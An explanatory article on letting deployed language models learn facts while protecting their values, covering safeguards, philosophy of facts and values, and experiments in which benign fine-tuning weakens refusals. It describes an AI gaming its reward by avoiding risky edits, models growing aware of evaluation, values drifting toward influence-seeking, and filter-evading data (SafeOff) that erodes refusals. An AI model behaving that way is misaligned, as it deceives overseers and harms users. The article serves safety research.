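# Letting Deployed AI Models Learn Facts and Skills While Protecting Their Values

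## Letting a deployed model learn facts and skills but not new values

Post-deployment learning is any lasting change in what an AI model knows or does that comes from its use after release. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do little of it. Their developers train them, fix their internal settings, test them and release them, and conversations after that do not change the model itself. Many researchers and some companies would like models to keep learning facts and skills in use. But the settings that hold a model's knowledge also hold its values, meaning its lasting dispositions about what to do, refuse or favour, which researchers infer from its behaviour. Some therefore propose letting a deployed model learn facts and skills while protecting its values. This proposal assumes that knowledge and values can be separated, both in the data from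 which a model learns and inside the model.

### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The adjustable numbers in it are called weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the online AI publication Transformer, describes a weight as the strength of a connection in a network, which controls how strongly the activity of one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training nudges them until the output is useful.

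A model's weights are arranged in layers, often several dozen, that process a prompt in order. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activations change with every prompt while the weights stay the same, so the activations show what information the model has extracted from a particular request.

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, from a vast body of text, and usually learns safety behaviour afterwards. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists the common methods for teaching that behaviour: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer; direct preference optimisation, which trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward step; and constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide the feedback. *Beyond Safe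 Data* (2026) is one exception, as it moves safety training into pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. A cheap and popular form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the model then computes with

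W + BA.

That makes 65,536 trainable numbers, one for every 256 in W. Transformer compares the addition to a sticky note in a cookbook. LoRA does not protect the model's values by itself. It leaves the original weights intact, but the model runs on the sum of those weights and the addition, so the addition can change its behavior, just as a sticky note can change how a cook makes the recipe underneath it.

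### Why developers want learning after release

A model with fixed weights goes out of date. The documentation for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 and warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, says more generally that models stay largely static once deployed and cannot acquire long-term capabilities. Developers can retrain a model, but that is slow and expensive. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) lists savings in computation and energy among the main benefits of better methods. It also notes that anyone who can feed data to a fast-learning model may be able to steer it towards false or harmful beliefs.

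Learning after deployment can do more than keep a model current. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that cannot learn its team's conventions and repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some deployed systems should never stop learning, when the world is too complicated to master in training and a usable signal of success keeps arriving after release. A checkers program that has solved the game does not need to keep learning. One of their examples of a system that benefits is Lyft's ride-matching system, which learned from live results and brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year.

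Another of their cases is Tab, the language model that suggests a programmer's next edit in Cursor's code editor. Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and releases new versions throughout the day. Behdin and colleagues report that Tab came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company collects billions of tokens of user interaction, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and can release the result as often as every five hours.

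A deployed model can learn without any change to its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three kinds of adaptation: within a single session, which vanishes when the session ends; through an external store of notes or documents; and through changes to the system's own parameters. Chatbots with a memory feature already use external stores. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to weights, because a developer can delete a bad document but has no reliable way to remove a bad pattern from a network. Damage from an external store is therefore easier to reverse, but a stored note can still alter a model's behaviour for months, so learning through stores and learning through weights both count as post-deployment learning.

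### What happens to tests done before release

Safety testing before release assumes that users will get the same model that evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning in use, the test report describes a model that nobody is running any more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when it is released. Users push back on its refusals, many of them security professionals with a legitimate need. Because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it begins to agree more often, and its refusal test results go out of date even though nobody has attacked it.

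Better tests before release do not remove the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes conversations from an earlier model's use, has a candidate model write the next reply, and obtains informative estimates of how often the candidate will misbehave after release. These estimates apply only to the candidate as it was when tested. Learning can also change how a model behaves under test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned four models on flattering, agreeable answers and found that they tended to become more aware of being evaluated, clearly in three of them. Measured misalignment rose by less than five percentage points. This result is not evidence of corrupted values, but it means that a later test may predict behavior in ordinary use less well than the first one did.

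Learning after deployment also removes what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the "last-mover advantage" of safety training. At present, safety training comes at or near the end, so it can correct problems from earlier training, and developers choose its data carefully. A model that learns on the job in effect goes through another training phase, which aims at success in the job and uses data that nobody selected for safety. The essay compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time.

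This argument shows that test results go out of date, which is a weaker claim than that the model gets worse. Developers can also test again. Jackson and colleagues run every Composer checkpoint through a set of evaluations before release, which is feasible because all users share one model. Where each user's copy learns separately, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a full test after every update infeasible. Repeated testing also depends on measuring the right thing. Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less often, and changed the reward. A change in behavior they weren't monitoring could have gone on for longer.

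Developers can also make safety training the last step again. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a short daily round of training on the model's character before each redeployment. It says companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public access to models with unlimited, unreadable updates, though competition from openly released models will likely push them toward doing so.

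### Four safeguards and a medical assistant

Suppose a hospital is already using an AI assistant when a new guideline raises the maximum daily dose of one drug for patients under specialist supervision. The assistant has to learn the new figure, but it also has to keep warning patients at home against doubling their dose and keep refusing to tell people how much of the drug would be lethal. This is difficult because the new training examples show the assistant recommending an amount it used to warn against. It could learn only that the higher dose is acceptable for this drug and these patients, or it might learn more broadly that high doses are acceptable and warnings are unwelcome.

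**Freezing layers** limits which weights the new training can change. Developers look for the layers that matter most for recognising and refusing harmful requests, hold those weights fixed, and train the others on the guideline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar separation as a design requirement, with "stable" components for safety behaviour and "plastic" ones that learn. It notes that current models have no such partition, since safety training and all other training shaped the same weights. A frozen layer also still depends on input from the layers before it. If those have changed, the question about a lethal dose may reach the frozen layer in a form that no longer triggers a refusal.

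**Confined updates** leave more of the network open to change but restrict the directions in which it may move. Think of the model's weights as one point in a space with an axis for every weight, so that a training step is an arrow, Δ, from the old point to a new one. Now suppose researchers have found a subspace S, a set of directions closed under addition and scaling, along which movement alters refusals. Projection splits the arrow into a part inside S, written PΔ, and a part outside it. The developer applies only the outside part:

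Δ′ = Δ − PΔ.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) belongs to this family and protects a safety subspace while a model adapts to one subject area after another. This helps the hospital only if learning to "state the higher dose" and learning to "drop the warning" move the model in different directions. If the directions are nearly the same, an S that covers them blocks the new guideline along with the damage, and an S that misses them lets both through.

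**Separate memory** leaves the core weights unchanged and stores the guideline in a document that the assistant looks up, or in an added module. Transformer describes one such design from Google, Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights in real time beside a frozen core. The great advantage of a document is that staff can read, correct and delete it. An entry with the new dose is harmless enough, but one recording that "clinicians here find the warnings tiresome" could still change the assistant's conduct without altering any weights.

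**Filtering** controls what the model learns from. The hospital would include the guideline but exclude, for example, conversations in which users argued the assistant out of a caution. This works only as far as harmful lessons can be recognized from the text, and often they can't. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), 84 of 138 rounds of fine-tuning on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* addresses this problem by selecting training examples according to how each would change the weights rather than how the text reads. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that filtering is harder during deployment because an attacker can supply a harmful lesson one innocent-looking piece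 at a time, whereas a filter on an ordinary fine-tuning job can check the whole dataset at once.

A developer can combine these methods, but it needs a **before-and-after comparison** to check whether they worked. The hospital would put the same questions to the old assistant and the new one. Some would ask for the new dose in wordings absent from the training examples, to check that the model had learned the guideline. Others would cover the patient at home, the lethal dose, other drugs and matters unrelated to medicine, where the answers should not have changed. An unintended change in values between the two versions is called value drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift limits, with automatic re-evaluation when a model differs too much from its tested state. Any such limit requires a way to measure that difference, which is hard to define for "values".

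### What researchers measure when they say "values"

Researchers usually measure refusals. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it answers unsafely. The requests come from existing collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and another language model often grades the replies, so the tests are cheap and easy to repeat.

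Most experiments on protecting a model's values while it learns measure little besides refusal, and a claim that a method "preserves safety" generally means that it preserves refusals on a particular list of requests. Some papers measure more. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* uses open-ended questions about a model's wishes or what it would do with power, and has a second model score the answers for agreement with human values. It also tests whether models will lie on factual questions. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) measures a character trait, the tendency to flatter and validate the user, separately from harmful compliance.

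Refusal is an imperfect measure even of safe answering. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned models on a general instruction-following dataset and had two automatic judges score the same checkpoints, one for harmful content and one for compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so the models were giving safe answers that were not refusals. The medical assistant should often do the same. If a user asks how much of a drug is too much, it should state the limit, describe the signs of overdose and say whom to call. A strict judge would penalise that answer. The instructions in *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, count a reply as harmful if it even discusses the behaviour in question without an explicit and firm refusal. A drop in refusals after an update may therefore reflect either worse values or just more useful answers.

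Safety researchers worry more about the opposite error. Anthropic (2026) separates harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues motives of its own. Refusal tests measure only harmful compliance, because they begin with a harmful request. Much of what could go wrong at the hospital involves no such request. An assistant could refuse every request in AdvBench and still answer a patient's ordinary question with the specialist dose and no mention of supervision. It could also lose its ability to reason about patient privacy by learning from empathetic conversations, an example Pacchiardi and colleagues give for a medical system.

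## Arguments about whether facts and values can be learned separately

Philosophers were arguing about facts and values long before language models existed. Their arguments help clarify what it would mean for the hospital's assistant to learn the new dose and keep its values, and they point to cases where that may not be possible. The hospital cannot use them to predict what a round of fine-tuning will do to its assistant.

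### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The case for separation usually starts with David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that moral writers move without remark from statements about what is the case to statements about what people ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading takes him to mean that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what is good or right. For example, the fact that a drug is safe at a higher dose under supervision does not entail that a doctor should prescribe it. The argument needs another premise, such as that the patient's recovery matters.

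Hume also held that we learn facts through reason, including which means lead to which ends, while the ends come from the passions, his word for desires and emotions. When a desire rests on a mistaken belief, correcting the belief is enough to end the desire. A thirsty man who learns that the water in his glass is contaminated stops wanting to drink it, though he is still thirsty. Developers hope that new facts will similarly change what a deployed model does without changing its ends.

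Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" supports the hope of learning facts and values separately less than it seems to. The gap concerns which conclusions follow logically from which premises, but training adjusts a model's weights in whatever way improves its output, whether or not the change is logically justified. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume seems to say that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause desires, so learning a fact can change what someone wants even if the fact doesn't logically require the change. In some experiments, training on facts or skills has shifted a language model's values.

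### The split between probabilities and utilities

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, turns the division into arithmetic. In the version that Leonard Savage published in 1954, an agent has beliefs about states of the world, which it cannot control, and desires about outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives his formula for the expected utility of an act f:

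U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s).

P(s) is the probability of state s, f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u is a number for how desirable that outcome is. Evidence changes P but not u.

Suppose the hospital's assistant has to choose between the standard and the higher dose for a supervised patient, who may or may not tolerate the higher one. The utilities, invented for illustration, are these:

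| | Patient tolerates the higher dose | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | partial relief, 70 | partial relief, 70 |
| Higher dose | full recovery, 100 | serious harm, 0 |

Before the assistant sees the guideline, it estimates a 0.6 probability that the patient will tolerate the higher dose. The higher dose then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, against 70 for the standard dose, so the assistant recommends the standard dose. The trials behind the guideline raise the probability to 0.9 for supervised patients. The expected utility of the higher dose is now 90, so the assistant recommends it, even though the utilities of the outcomes haven't changed. For a patient at home, where nobody would catch an early reaction, the probability is still 0.6 and the assistant still recommends the standard dose.

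Worse values could produce the same change in recommendation. If the probability stays at 0.6 but the utility of serious harm rises from 0 to 30, the assistant gives less weight to harming patients. The higher dose then scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72, so the assistant again recommends it. Someone who saw only the recommendation for the supervised patient could not tell whether the probability or the utility had changed. The recommendation for the patient at home would show which, because only the assistant with the altered utility recommends the higher dose there too.

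Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, together they determine a single probability function and, apart from the choice of scale, the agent's utilities. His assumptions are demanding. An outcome's value must never depend on the state in which it occurs, so its description has to include everything that matters, such as "lemonade in hot weather" rather than "lemonade". Richard Jeffrey's rival theory drops the division between states and outcomes and lets an agent have beliefs and desires about the same propositions. It fits real decisions better, but one set of preferences can match two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce addresses this by adding conditions on the agent's beliefs themselves. The counterpart for a model would be to ask it how likely the patient is to tolerate the dose, as well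 as which dose to give.

Both theories treat desire as distinct from belief. If wanting something were just believing it to be good, evidence about what is good would change desires directly. David Lewis claimed to prove that an agent whose desires had to match its beliefs about what is good could not stay coherent as it learned, but several philosophers have since proposed versions of the desire-as-belief view that his proof does not rule out.

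The same weights produce a language model's utilities and its probabilities, so developers have no separate table of utilities to lock while they update the probabilities. People may be similar. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on motivation, argues that a human value is not a single piece of brain, concept or plan. For instance, meeting an old friend may bring a feeling of warmth, but without the old habits of being together, the feeling can fade and the friendship may not resume. The essay allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate.

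### What a new fact can change

As the worked example shows, developers want a factual update to change how the assistant acts without changing its values. They want to prevent a new fact from making the assistant care less about harm, for example, even if the fact is true.

Some updates fit neither description. Suppose an assistant that has always avoided cruelty learns that certain patients whom doctors had considered unconscious can feel pain. It now counts a routine procedure done on them without anaesthetic as cruel. One can say that the assistant has the same value and understands better where it applies, or that an assistant which now objects to things it used to recommend has, for practical purposes, different values. The dispute affects the safeguards, because a before-and-after comparison that counts every changed verdict as value drift would flag this update.

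### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call concepts like "cruel" thick. Calling an act cruel describes it, roughly as causing suffering, and normally also condemns it. "Bad" is a thin concept because it condemns without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out two well-known arguments that thick concepts undermine a clean separation of facts from values.

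Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a fact can entail an evaluation, using the word "rude" as her example. If a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, she argued, nobody can consistently deny that it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. The common reply applies the same reasoning to "lewd", a word that carries a moral outlook many people reject. An overt sexual display would then be lewd, and so in some way bad. Yet a person can agree that the display was overt and see nothing wrong with it, so the condemnation seems to come from something besides the facts.

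John McDowell thought that an outsider could not learn to use a word like "lewd" without being able at least to imagine sharing the sexual morality behind it. The outsider could not predict which new cases the community would call lewd, because no purely factual description picks out exactly those cases. Stephan Burton's analysis still separates description from evaluation. On his account, "selfish" means bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. The description does not settle which instances are bad, so an outsider who knew only the description would misapply the word.

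A medical assistant has to understand words like "cruel", "negligent" and "undignified", but if McDowell is right, developers cannot teach a model to apply such words reliably from data stripped of all evaluation. A model could still understand a moral outlook without sharing it, just as a historian can learn what Victorians would have called lewd without coming to disapprove of it. McDowell's argument is therefore a stronger objection to filtering out value-laden text than to protecting the model's own values.

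### When a fact dissolves the category

An agent's ontology is its picture of what kinds of things the world contains. The agent undergoes an ontological shift if its values refer to something in that picture and it then learns that no such thing exists. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model of the world.

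De Blanc's proposal is to translate. The agent builds a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one, and gives each new state the utility of its old counterpart:

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s)).

If a new state corresponds to several old ones, the map φ gives each old state a probability, and the agent averages their utilities using those probabilities. A search program looks for the map under which each model best predicts the other's behaviour. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four places and then discovers has five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old inner places. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as most people would expect.

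This case is easy because the agent valued an end of the corridor. If it had valued the second place from the left, the same map would have given the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. No fact about the corridor makes these utilities correct. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not workable for large ontologies.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives examples closer to ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. A language model that values conscious welfare might later decide that consciousness does not exist. It could then keep valuing what people ordinarily mean by "consciousness", attach the value to something else, or conclude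 that nothing matters. The first looks like the old value applied in a new setting, while the last is plainly a change of values.

### Value systematization

Values can also change by becoming simpler. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) is named for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism, which treats many ordinary moral intuitions as special cases of maximising welfare. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only as a means, and start lying whenever lying is useful. Ngo suggests that in an AI, a value such as appearing trustworthy could turn into gaining influence over people.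 A better outcome is also possible, in which obedience and human morality combine into doing what people would want under ideal conditions.

Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which he calls conservatism. How simple a value is depends on the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. Factual learning can therefore affect values, because a value that was complicated to represent may become simple once the model has learned a new concept. Narrow experience can instead make values narrower. For example, an AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if it is fine-tuned where money is the only resource.

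A commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W instead, when it could use W as a shortcut and keep checking its plans against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that such values often conflict or leave cases undecided, and that a capable mind will try to fix the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. The commenter replied that people whose values conflict still choose, after some hesitation. Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative. He also expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains are smaller and learn from less data, so they need simple rules more.

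### Reflection in a model that remembers

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that post-deployment learning lets a model keep its conclusions about its own goals after a conversation ends. If a model notices that helpfulness and honesty conflict and ranks one above the other, it can save that ranking in its notes or weights. Any copies that share its memory get the ranking too. The essay predicts that models will often have reason to think about their goals, because goals conflict, instructions don't cover unfamiliar situations, and developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, expresses the hope that Claude will reflect on its core values and endorse them.

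One reply is that an agent can think about how to achieve its goals without questioning the goals themselves. The medical assistant can ask whether a text message or a phone call works better as a reminder without asking whether patients' health is worth protecting. The essay accepts that reflection may not spread to top-level goals. But planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so even an agent built purely for competence will probably have the habit of questioning goals. Only experiments can settle whether it ever questions its main goals.

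Reflection might also improve values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and see only two options, to divide it or to fight. On reflection they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want is better for both than the split they first had in mind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent gains in expectation if it refines its values before it acts, by breaking a coarse option into finer ones. They assume that the agent expects the option's average value to stay the same but thinks that its versions may differ in value. For example, an option worth 5 might turn out to have two equally likely versions, worth 8 and 2. The average is still 5, but the agent can now choose the version worth 8.

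The theorem gives a reason not to forbid reflection altogether. But it measures the gain from reflection by the agent's own utilities, so an agent with bad values would benefit too. It also covers only more precise versions of commitments the agent already has. It would apply to an assistant that works out what respecting a patient's wishes requires, but not to one that gives up honesty for the sake of general welfare.

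### The cost of fixed values

Permanently fixing a model's values also protects the mistaken ones, though a developer might prefer to do it because learning facts can change values in so many ways. Suppose the developers trained the hospital's assistant to give a terminal diagnosis to the family first, and the hospital later decides that patients should hear it first. If the safeguard works perfectly, the assistant can learn to state the new policy but will still tell the family first.

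The same problem arises for whole societies, whose values change over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how norms develop when people use AI often. It warns that if alignment does not adapt, it risks value lock-in, where today's values persist because the AI systems people rely on keep reinforcing them.

Developers could revise a model's values from time to time, using new preference data or amended principles. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because the system would still be optimising a target, only with updated content. The paper calls instead for a value system that can revise the framework through which it understands values. But if a model can revise that framework while it works, its developers have no fixed standard for judging whether a change has corrected its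 values or corrupted them, which would defeat much of the purpose of the safeguards.

A more modest aim is to stop values from changing as a side effect of learning something else, while giving people a separate way to change them deliberately. The hospital could then amend the rule about diagnoses, test the result and release it, but a stray pattern in clinicians' conversations could not change the rule. It is less clear what to do when a new fact changes how a value applies. If the assistant must wait for approval before it counts the procedure on seemingly unconscious patients as cruel, the staff stay in control, but the assistant will keep recommending a painful procedure until they decide.

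## Experiments in which harmless training data weakens refusals

Training a model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2023, in models from several companies and with datasets that contain almost nothing about crime, weapons or abuse. The effect ranges from barely any change in refusals to a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the share of unsafe answers.

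Most of the experiments test a model on a list of harmful requests before and after training it on harmless data. Only the training changes between the two tests, so a large rise in unsafe answers that recurs across datasets and repeated runs is good evidence that the training caused it. It is much harder to tell which feature of the training was responsible, because the experiments usually differ from each other in several ways.

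### The first results

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass each on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The increases were slightly smaller with Dolly. After Llama-2 was trained on a third dataset, of instructions about images, its share rose from 0% to 18.8%.

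Deliberate attacks weakened refusals far more than harmless data did. Training on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. After training on harmless data, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless.

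### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, showed how little harmless data it can take to weaken a model's refusals. They tested three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the standard release, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. They then trained each version on the same 100 ordinary Alpaca examples five times over. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

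| Llama version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard release | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 safety examples added | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples added | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The Qwen models ended between 63.6% and 72.4% after 100 examples with all weights trainable, and Dolly gave similar results in both families. The method of safety training made little difference. A Llama model trained to refuse with direct preference optimisation went from 0% to 67%. The result also held on another test, StrongReject, where the Llama version with the most safety training resisted 90% of harmful requests before the 100 examples and 47% after.

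Guo and colleagues also tested whether safety is more fragile than other things a model has learned. They trained separate copies of the two models on science questions, then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on the science test fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. These losses were much smaller than the drop in refusals, and the researchers attribute the difference to changes they measured in the network's last layers.

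The training also damaged general knowledge. The standard Llama release fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after 100 examples. After 5,000 it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A developer would notice damage on that scale and probably wouldn't release the model. The LoRA results are more worrying in practice because the standard release still scored 65.3% on MMLU after 5,000 examples but answered 44.8% of harmful requests unsafely.

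### Everyday instructions, mathematics and medicine

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* makes the broadest comparison of datasets and covers models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In its main experiments, seven models were each trained with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, three times per dataset, for a total of 21 runs per dataset. Training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and a set of programming instructions in 15. The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for the programming instructions. After training on Alpaca, a Llama model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began its answer with advice on planning the robbery.

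Two datasets with narrower tasks weakened refusals much less. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did not raise compliance with harmful requests by as much as four points in any model. GSM8K, a set of math word problems, was also harmless in most models, but it raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, but in the larger comparison the same model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests after training on that dataset, slightly less than before. The difference must come from the training settings or the safety tests.

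Repeated runs with the same model and data could also differ by as much as 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. The safety tests themselves add further noise. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same loss of refusals in models that take audio. But the only commercial model in these experiments is GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and the largest open model has 32 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show how the strongest current models would respond.

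The MedQA result seems encouraging for the hospital, but it may not apply to the new dosing guideline, because the guideline requires the model to do something it was trained to avoid and exam questions rarely do.

### Similarity to harmful examples

One explanation for the weakened refusals is that some harmless examples push the weights in nearly the same direction as harmful ones would. Researchers can measure this by comparing gradients, the changes to the weights that each example would cause. If these examples caused all of the weakening, a developer could remove them and train safely on the rest.

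Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples with two existing methods and training on the 100 that conflicted most with safety, the 100 that conflicted least, or 100 at random. They report that all three sets broke safety to a comparable degree. They give figures only for the random and least conflicting sets, and these differ more than that summary implies. In the Llama version with 256 added safety examples, the attack success rate was 83.0% after training on the random set, and 54.2% or 61.8% after training on the least conflicting set, depending on the ranking method. In the version with 10,000 added safety examples, the second ranking's least conflicting set led to a higher rate than the random set, 70.6% against 63.4%. Choosing examples with little conflict often helped, but never came close to preserving the model's refusals.

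Similarity to safety data does not explain much either. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on each of three instruction datasets. The model gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of harmful requests after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but to almost none after training on up to 50,000 examples from ORCA. ORCA was the most similar of the three to a public safety dataset, but its similarity score was only 0.013, which Kim and colleagues considered too low to be the main reason for the difference.

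Looking for harmful content in the usual sense is not a reliable way to find the training examples that weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which scores individual examples by the damage they do, notes that harmless examples of this kind can evade filters that catch toxic text.

### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose that how much a harmless example weakens refusals depends on how the model would have responded to it before training. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous. Training on a normal answer to such a request teaches the model to comply where it would have refused, and it may then also comply with requests that really are harmful.

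They first tested the idea by inserting alarming keywords into harmless instructions and leaving the harmless answers unchanged. With four keywords at the end of each instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 94% of the instructions. After training on the answers, it failed to refuse only 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With the same four keywords scattered through the text, it initially refused 91% of the instructions, but after training it failed to refuse 69% of the harmful requests. With one keyword placed within the text, it initially refused only 33% of the instructions, and after training it failed to refuse only 11% of the harmful requests.

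Wang and colleagues conclude that training weakens refusals only when two conditions are both met. The model must start out refusing many of the training examples, and there must be no easy pattern that lets it learn the new answers without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. When the keywords always come at the end, for example, the model can learn to ignore the end. Each combination had only one training run, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the exact figures.

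They then built SafeOff, a dataset of 1,000 harmless instructions reworded so that the model would be more likely to refuse them. Llama Guard, an automatic content filter, flagged none of the examples. They compared SafeOff with ordinary Alpaca data and openly harmful data in three models. A judge scored the models' answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

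| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | SafeOff | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

These scores are more informative than a count of refusals. After longer training on SafeOff, the smaller Llama model answered 94% of the harmful requests without a refusal phrase, but its average score was only 2.47, which means many of those answers would have been little help to a criminal.

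Another test supports the proposed cause more directly. Wang and colleagues wrote four versions of the same 100 instructions and paired each version with the same answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. The more often it had refused a version, the more harmful its replies to AdvBench were after training on that version, with average scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03.

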